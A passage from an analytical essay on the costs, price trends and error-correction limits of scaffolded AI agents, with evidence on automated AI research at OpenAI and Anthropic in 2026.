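With a constant hazard, longer horizons also help more than lower prices. Cutting the price of a call tenfold moves the original crossing point from 15.5 to 32 hours, while just doubling the agent's 50% horizon moves it to 31 hours. Lower prices matter more with a κ of 0.7, where the same tenfold cut moves the crossing point from 25 to 71 hours. The default five-hour horizon is from 2025 and is now out of date. If an hour of agent work still cost $17.60, a 12-hour horizon, METR's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would move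 the crossing points from 15.5 to 37 hours and from 25 to 60 hours.

The more favourable curve may understate the number of retries needed, though, if it comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the earlier example, with half-lives of 16 hours and 1 hour, each easy 16-hour task needs two attempts on average, and each hard one needs about 65,000. The agent's overall success rate on these tasks is about 25%, which would imply an average of four attempts per success if they were all equally hard. A sensible user would give up on the hard tasks after a few failures, leaving half of the work undone.

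### Falling prices at a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI's objection to Ord depends on how fast prices fall after a model's release. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about a threefold improvement a year to more efficient algorithms.

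Meanwhile, the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. To the extent that the newest models cost more to run on the same questions, this supports Ord's suspicion that hourly costs at the frontier are rising.

Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months.

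Later measurements showed an even faster fall. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated the lowest cost of reaching each score on five collections of mathematics, science and game problems. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that this cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 had cost about $0.30 per question to reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

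Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price of a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year), but by only 32% a quarter after two years (about fivefold a year). Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the initial fall comes from shrinking profits, and the computing power needed for the same work has fallen less than the price.

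Developers may also have trained their models for these particular tests, and real users do not switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. A more basic limitation here is that all five collections consist of separate problems. The price of answering one science question could fall much faster than the price of a week-long project.

If similar declines apply to agents, however, Ord's gap between possible and affordable work is temporary. At $350 per hour of work and a 50% success rate, o3 costs almost six times as much per success as a person. If the price of that capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, each success will cost less than a person's within nine to thirteen months.

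The delay gets longer if each new generation starts at a higher price. Suppose the hourly cost of the best agents triples every year relative to wages, and the price of any fixed capability falls fivefold a year. Each year's new capability then takes about eight months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If the horizon of the best agents doubles every four months, the affordable horizon doubles about every seven. Even if the hourly cost of the best agents rises 18-fold a year, the affordable horizon still doubles about every 11 months. Ord could therefore be right that practical use is falling further behind, even while the length of affordable tasks keeps growing exponentially, as long as prices continue to fall.

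### The uncertain price of a completed task

A lower price per token may not mean a lower price per task, because a newer model may use more tokens. Zhu (2026) studied both prices in *The Price of Intelligence*. To compare prices at equal quality, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and measured how the price of a given level of capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026.

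By this measure the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. The average price of the models on offer rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from companies selling more capable models at similar prices. The entire decline happened in 2025, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also found that removing six benchmarks with signs of possible contamination slowed the estimated decline but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

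For the price per completed task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results point in different directions:

| Method and period | Estimated annual change |
|---|---|
| All months together, April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise |
| Seven-month windows, September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise |
| Thirteen-month windows, March to July 2026 | 38% fall |

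The sign of the estimated change depends on the window partly because a method that compares 13 months at a time gives no estimate until it has 13 months of data. Its results start almost a year after those of the method that uses all months together, so the three estimates describe different periods. All three are also compatible with no change. The 13-month estimate, for instance, has an interval from a 77% fall to an 86% rise.

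Better statistics cannot fix this, because the data are too limited. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month, so the calculation misses any change in how many tokens a given model used. In the November version of the paper, Zhu withdrew an earlier version's per-task result because the data do not establish it.

These estimates do not contradict Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold decline. Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level in Emberson and Roodman's analysis, Zhu's per-task data include only 14, too few to test that estimate.

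For long tasks, more capability at the same price may be better than the same capability at a lower price. In the feasibility model with a constant hazard, doubling the horizon at a fixed price extends the range of affordable tasks about as much as cutting the price by a factor of eight or nine. Zhu finds that new models bring more capability at similar prices. If higher benchmark scores translate into longer horizons, this helps agents more than a 40% annual price fall suggests.

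### Training budgets and Millidge's ceiling

In 2023 Millidge forecast that spending on a single training run would reach a ceiling of about $10 billion within five to ten years, after which efficiency would matter more than added resources. If he is right, developers will lose one of their main ways of making models more reliable.

The ceiling may arrive early in that period, or before it. Separate research by Epoch AI, cited by Hindustan Times, found that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a frontier training run cost $100 million in spring 2023, one at the end of 2026 would cost $10 billion.

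Total budgets are already well above that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. These are company totals, so they do not show whether any single run has reached Millidge's figure.

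Such growth cannot last long. At the present rate, Anthropic's annual spending would reach about $2.5 trillion in three years. Millidge may have set the limit too low, but his reason for expecting a limit still holds.

Agents could keep improving even if training hit a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If that continued, a fixed budget for running models would buy three times as much work each year. But demand for computation is growing too, because an agent makes many model calls to complete one task. Clubic cites a forecast by research firm Gartner that the cost of running an agent-based process could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models.

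### Which limit the cost evidence supports

The argument for a limit has three possible conclusions: that some necessary work is impossible with any amount of money, compute or time, that the resources it needs grow exponentially with its length, or that agents cost more than people.

The claim about exponential growth holds for work that nobody can check until the end. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute. At the calculator's default prices, that would buy one success on a task of about 121 hours, or three working weeks, if the hazard is constant and the only check comes at the end. With a κ of 0.7, the task could be about 420 hours long. With a constant hazard, a budget ten times larger would add only about 16 hours.

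If a reliable reviewer could check each hour of work separately, the same $40 billion would pay for about 730 million hours. For work that can be checked this way, the cost evidence supports only the claim that agents sometimes cost more than people. This is most likely when the newest models work on tasks near the limit of their ability, and price trends suggest that the extra cost is often temporary.

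The evidence on prices cannot show whether some work is impossible at any price. Cheaper attempts do not help if a model never finds the right answer to a step, or if no checker can recognise it.

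## Arguments for and against reaching general intelligence this way

Authors, engineers and civil servants make errors every day but still finish long projects, because they catch most errors in time with the help of notes, colleagues and inspections. If agents can work in the same way, premise 2 of the argument for a limit, that general intelligence requires very many dependent steps, is much less of an obstacle than it appears.

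### How institutions handle mistakes

Institutions use many of the same methods as scaffolds. A checklist divides a job into small steps, a second medical opinion works like a vote, an audit serves as a checker, and ledgers store what nobody could remember. These methods make otherwise fatal errors recoverable. A contract with the wrong date does no harm if a lawyer spots the mistake before anyone signs. Since these methods are procedures, software can follow them too.

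One reply is that people learn from their errors, while calling a language model doesn't change the model. Suppose a long project has 50 kinds of pitfall, and each occurs 20 times. A worker who makes each mistake only once makes 50 errors, while an agent that never learns makes 1,000. If each error takes 15 minutes to repair, the worker spends about 12 hours on repairs and the agent spends 250. If each error has a 1% chance of ending the project, the worker has a 61% chance of finishing and the agent has a 0.004% chance.

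Notes can narrow this gap. A scaffold can record that a certain function counts from zero and include that note in later prompts. If notes prevented 90% of the repeated errors, the agent would make 145 errors and finish 23% of the time. But a note helps only if the scaffold retrieves it at the right moment, and some lessons are hard to write down. For example, experienced editors often sense that a chapter fails before they can explain why.

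Colleagues also catch more errors when they differ from one another. If five reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws, about one flaw in 3,000 gets past all five when their misses are independent, but 20% do when the reviewers are copies of a model with identical blind spots. Real models fall between these extremes, and the shared errors Kim, Garg and colleagues found suggest that even a team of models from different companies is less diverse than it looks. Agents do have one advantage over human colleagues, because a scaffold can give a lesson that one copy has written down to all the others at once.

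The ability to notice that a plan is failing may be harder to reproduce. Institutions survive bad procedures partly because somebody sees that one doesn't fit the case and departs from it. A scaffold written for one kind of task can hide an agent's lack of this judgement, because the programmer has already made the difficult decisions. The agent looks capable until something happens that the program doesn't cover. In the research trials by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent kept to the same direction for more than four days after rejecting its other ideas. People persist with failing plans too, so the difference is one of degree.

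Anthropic has some evidence on this ability. According to The Decoder, the company looked at 129 moments when people had taken a poor detour, and Claude proposed the better next step 64% of the time, up from 51%. A person had gone wrong in every case, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude would abandon a plan that was working.

### Herd's missing parts

Seth Herd, who studied complex human thought with neural-network models of the brain for about 23 years, made an early and detailed case that scaffolds could lead to general intelligence. His 2023 essay *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* compares a language model to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no goals, no senses and no memory of past events. Such a person would also lack executive function, the psychologists' term for the ways in which a brain directs its own thinking. The argument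 runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models already do much of what people do automatically when they use language.
2. Human intelligence comes from combining such automatic abilities with memory, senses and executive function.
3. Software around the model can supply the missing parts, and AutoGPT and other early agents already had crude versions of them.
4. The parts strengthen one another, so the whole can do more than the parts would separately.

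For example, memory lets an agent recall which strategy failed last time, and executive function directs it to try another. Herd later estimated that this approach needs perhaps ten times as many model calls as ordinary prompting, depending on the complexity of the problem. He thought agents could reach roughly human level this way, but that further progress might be much slower because the models learn from text written by people.

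A tenfold overhead would be acceptable for most work. The voting formula also gives ten for a million steps when the model is right 90% of the time. But Herd did not derive his number from error rates or task lengths, so it is a guess about how much overhead planning and remembering add. His estimate would hold for long projects only if the added parts introduced few errors.

The fourth step is the least secure, because parts can also weaken one another. If memory, perception, planning and language each work correctly in 95% of cycles, and fail independently, all four work in only 81%. A false memory that the scaffold keeps retrieving could do more damage than having no memory. Herd expected some things to work less well than hoped, noted that calls would still take time and cost money, and acknowledged that larger models might overtake the approach.

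Part of the forecast has come true, since AI companies now sell scaffolded agents as major products. But scaffolds did not turn the models of 2023 into general intelligences. One forum commenter predicted, with more than 50% confidence, that GPT-4 in the right scaffold would reach about human level, though nobody has shown such a scaffold.

### Many small agents

Meyerson and colleagues go further than Herd. They present their million-step method as an alternative to building more capable models, and write that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for scaffolds to do the rest. They think small models could do most of the work, and that this would be safer because each agent would see only a narrow task and have little influence beyond it.

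For this approach to lead to general intelligence, nearly all cognitive work would have to divide into steps small enough that the model's most likely answer to each is correct. Somebody would also have to find that division at an affordable cost, and errors would have to differ from one sample to the next. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the first two conditions are uncertain. They are hopeful because a language model's own computation already divides into simple operations on a chip, so a useful division may exist somewhere between those operations and the whole problem.

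That comparison is weak. A chip's operations produce a good answer only when combined with billions of numbers that training has adjusted to work together, while a step in a scaffold has to make sense by itself, from a short prompt.

Steps that require new ideas pose another difficulty. Meyerson and colleagues expect some of these steps to involve uncertainty that nobody can remove. If a scaffold uses voting to choose the next experiment, the votes show how often the model suggests each experiment, but they may reveal little about which one would work.

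A more modest version of the case does not need agents to be fully general. Most work applies known methods to familiar situations, and an agent could do that part and ask a person for help with the rest. If it handled 99% of the problems, one person's output might rise almost a hundredfold, but only if the remaining 1% had previously taken 1% of the person's time. If they had taken half of it, output would only double. General intelligence as defined here also includes unfamiliar projects, so an agent that always needed help with them would fall short of it, even if it was very valuable.

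### Objections that free error correction would not answer

Yann LeCun does not think language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence, partly because their errors compound. He also thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the world works, learned from richer sources than text, to predict the results of its actions. If he is right, an agent with perfect error correction would still plan badly in situations that text describes poorly.

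Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, puts more weight on reliability. He argues that the models depend on patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably on cases outside those patterns, and he wants engineers to combine them with systems that reason by explicit rules. Scaffolds partly do this already when they use a test suite or the proof assistant Lean, which apply explicit rules and catch errors that a model misses. These checks help only where somebody has written rules that cover the case.

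One form of the objection about learning is that an agent repeats its mistakes, though good checks and notes can make these less harmful. The other is that an agent cannot acquire skills it never had. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise, which in most cases do not exist. Simulations would not replace the missing data, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand.

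The essay argues against the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce superintelligence in every field, but its reasoning also applies to scaffolded agents. An agent managing a regional bus company would find few records of how good managers handled strikes, and might wait years to learn whether it had handled one well. Retrying would not help, because the agent could not go through the same strike twice.

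Wide use of agents could supply some of the missing data. Dwarkesh Patel, whose view the essay cites as similar to its own, writes that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed". If agents worked in thousands of bus companies, developers could train later models on what happened there. This would take longer than improving a model inside a laboratory, but the objection would then be about how long progress takes.

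Whether these objections would still hold if error correction were free depends on what "free" means. It could mean that today's checks and retries used no resources, or that every step had a perfect check that used none.

| Objection | Today's checks cost nothing | A perfect, free check exists for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compound over long chains | Answered where checks are strict | Answered |
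| Models fail on unusual cases | Answered where rules cover the case and the model is sometimes right | Answered if the model is ever right |
| Agents repeat old mistakes | Harmless where checks catch them | Answered |
| Agents cannot practise most skills | Stands | Mostly answered, because the checks would show what works |
| Models lack an ability that planning needs | Stands | Stands, unless training can supply the ability |

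The two columns differ most in the fourth row. A developer could also use a perfect check to train a model, by rewarding it each time its work passed. Models therefore lack practice data largely because developers lack ways to recognise good work, and cheaper tokens do not provide those.

### What training has taken over from scaffolds

The dispute about scaffolds may be temporary. In 2023 programmers prompted models to plan, act and then review their answers. Models have since been trained to do much of this themselves. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, completed far longer chains of additions in one response than DeepSeek-V3 did. In OpenAI's Codex, the model selects which tool to use next.

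More elaborate scaffolds also seem to help less as models improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to lose their advantage on tasks that a single agent already did fairly well. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on 70 chains of sixteen problems, a scaffold with checks raised the number GPT-6 Astra completed only from 65 to all 70. That gain is uncertain, because a system that fails about 4% of the time could still succeed 70 times in a row.

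But those chains were short. At the same error rate per problem, a single call would succeed on about 48% of 160-problem chains and 0.06% of 1,600-problem chains. So a scaffold that adds little at one length could be indispensable at a hundred times that length. Training may let a single call do more with each generation of models, and scaffolds could still extend that by combining many calls.

A more capable model would still need a scaffold for other tasks. The scaffold has to run a program's tests, because a model can't learn from training whether the current version passes them. It also stores files too large for the context window, keeps records of last month's work, limits spending, and asks a person for permission before an irreversible action.

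Training also does not eliminate the extra computation needed to correct errors. A model that checks its own reasoning uses extra tokens where a scaffold would use extra calls, and errors can compound within a long response as well as between responses. How much checking a task needs and whether the checks work matter more than whether ordinary code or the model starts them.

Developers can also pass on lessons from past work by training a new model on records of what earlier agents did. Until that model is available, an agent still depends on its notes. A firm's confidential lessons may never reach the developer.

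### AI research as a test

AI research involves both long routine tasks and decisions about what to try next, and companies that build agents use them in this research every day. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would choose its own questions and need less supervision to run experiments.

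In the six months before the September report, over half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is evidence that agents can't yet correct themselves throughout a long task, but it also suggests that many of their errors were recoverable. If 15 tasks in 100 succeeded without help, for example, then more than 15 others succeeded with it. OpenAI does not say how many interventions corrected a mistake, and some may have happened because a researcher changed their mind.

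On 18 November OpenAI reported that agents working on their own succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers delegate.

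Agents sometimes do worse on work that is easier to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents succeeded on 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Software is usually easier to test than a written summary, and the lower success rates for building it may simply reflect failures that tests expose and a plausible summary would hide.

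OpenAI's method of measuring success raises a similar concern. In the September report, OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks are probably the hardest to check, so the success rates are least informative about the work where errors are hardest to correct. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

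Ramez Naam reads the company's data less favourably, putting the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. This estimate is compatible with the success rates on much longer tasks, because agents can do some kinds of long task well while failing at many short tasks of other kinds.

#### Who has the ideas

People still make most decisions about direction. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens that OpenAI's agents generated between January and August. But token counts are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence.

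Interviews with the researchers are more informative. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

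This is weak evidence that agents can come up with research ideas, and stronger evidence that they can improve a person's ideas. The same researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Agents without this guidance have done worse. Reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues, and models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

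#### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic uses a different measure. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. It at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning it can do large pieces under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

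The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much the model improved. If Claude was already close to leading many kinds of task in February, a small improvement could have been enough for it to lead all of those. The index also measures who does the work, not the error rate, so a task can count as one that Claude leads even if the supervisor often sends the work back.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, which it sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation. If these models tend to overestimate Claude's role, the 26% figure is too high, and the separate raters would probably share the error.

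Both companies measured themselves, and both sell the agents in question. OpenAI's evidence includes a poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred its newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Such answers show that the researchers value the tool but are hard to convert into a rate of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February, cites earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Those evaluators' results could be more informative than either company's own figures.

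#### Is research getting faster?

If agents could do most AI research, progress in AI should speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, because other work can slow progress. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, with computing power as another constraint.

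Reviewing agents' work would be a serious burden at OpenAI too. In October its agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. If each hour of that work took 12 minutes to review, each researcher would spend more than nine hours a day reviewing. So researchers must be reviewing the work faster than that, leaving much of it to automatic checks, or not checking all of it.

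So far, the models have improved much more slowly than agent use has grown. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Some of the agents' recent work may also not have reached a finished model yet.

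AI research is probably a favourable case for agents, because the laboratories have excellent records, plenty of computing power and staff who can repair a scaffold when it breaks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between agents' performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general intelligence. Some experiments try to measure this gap by having agents run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.
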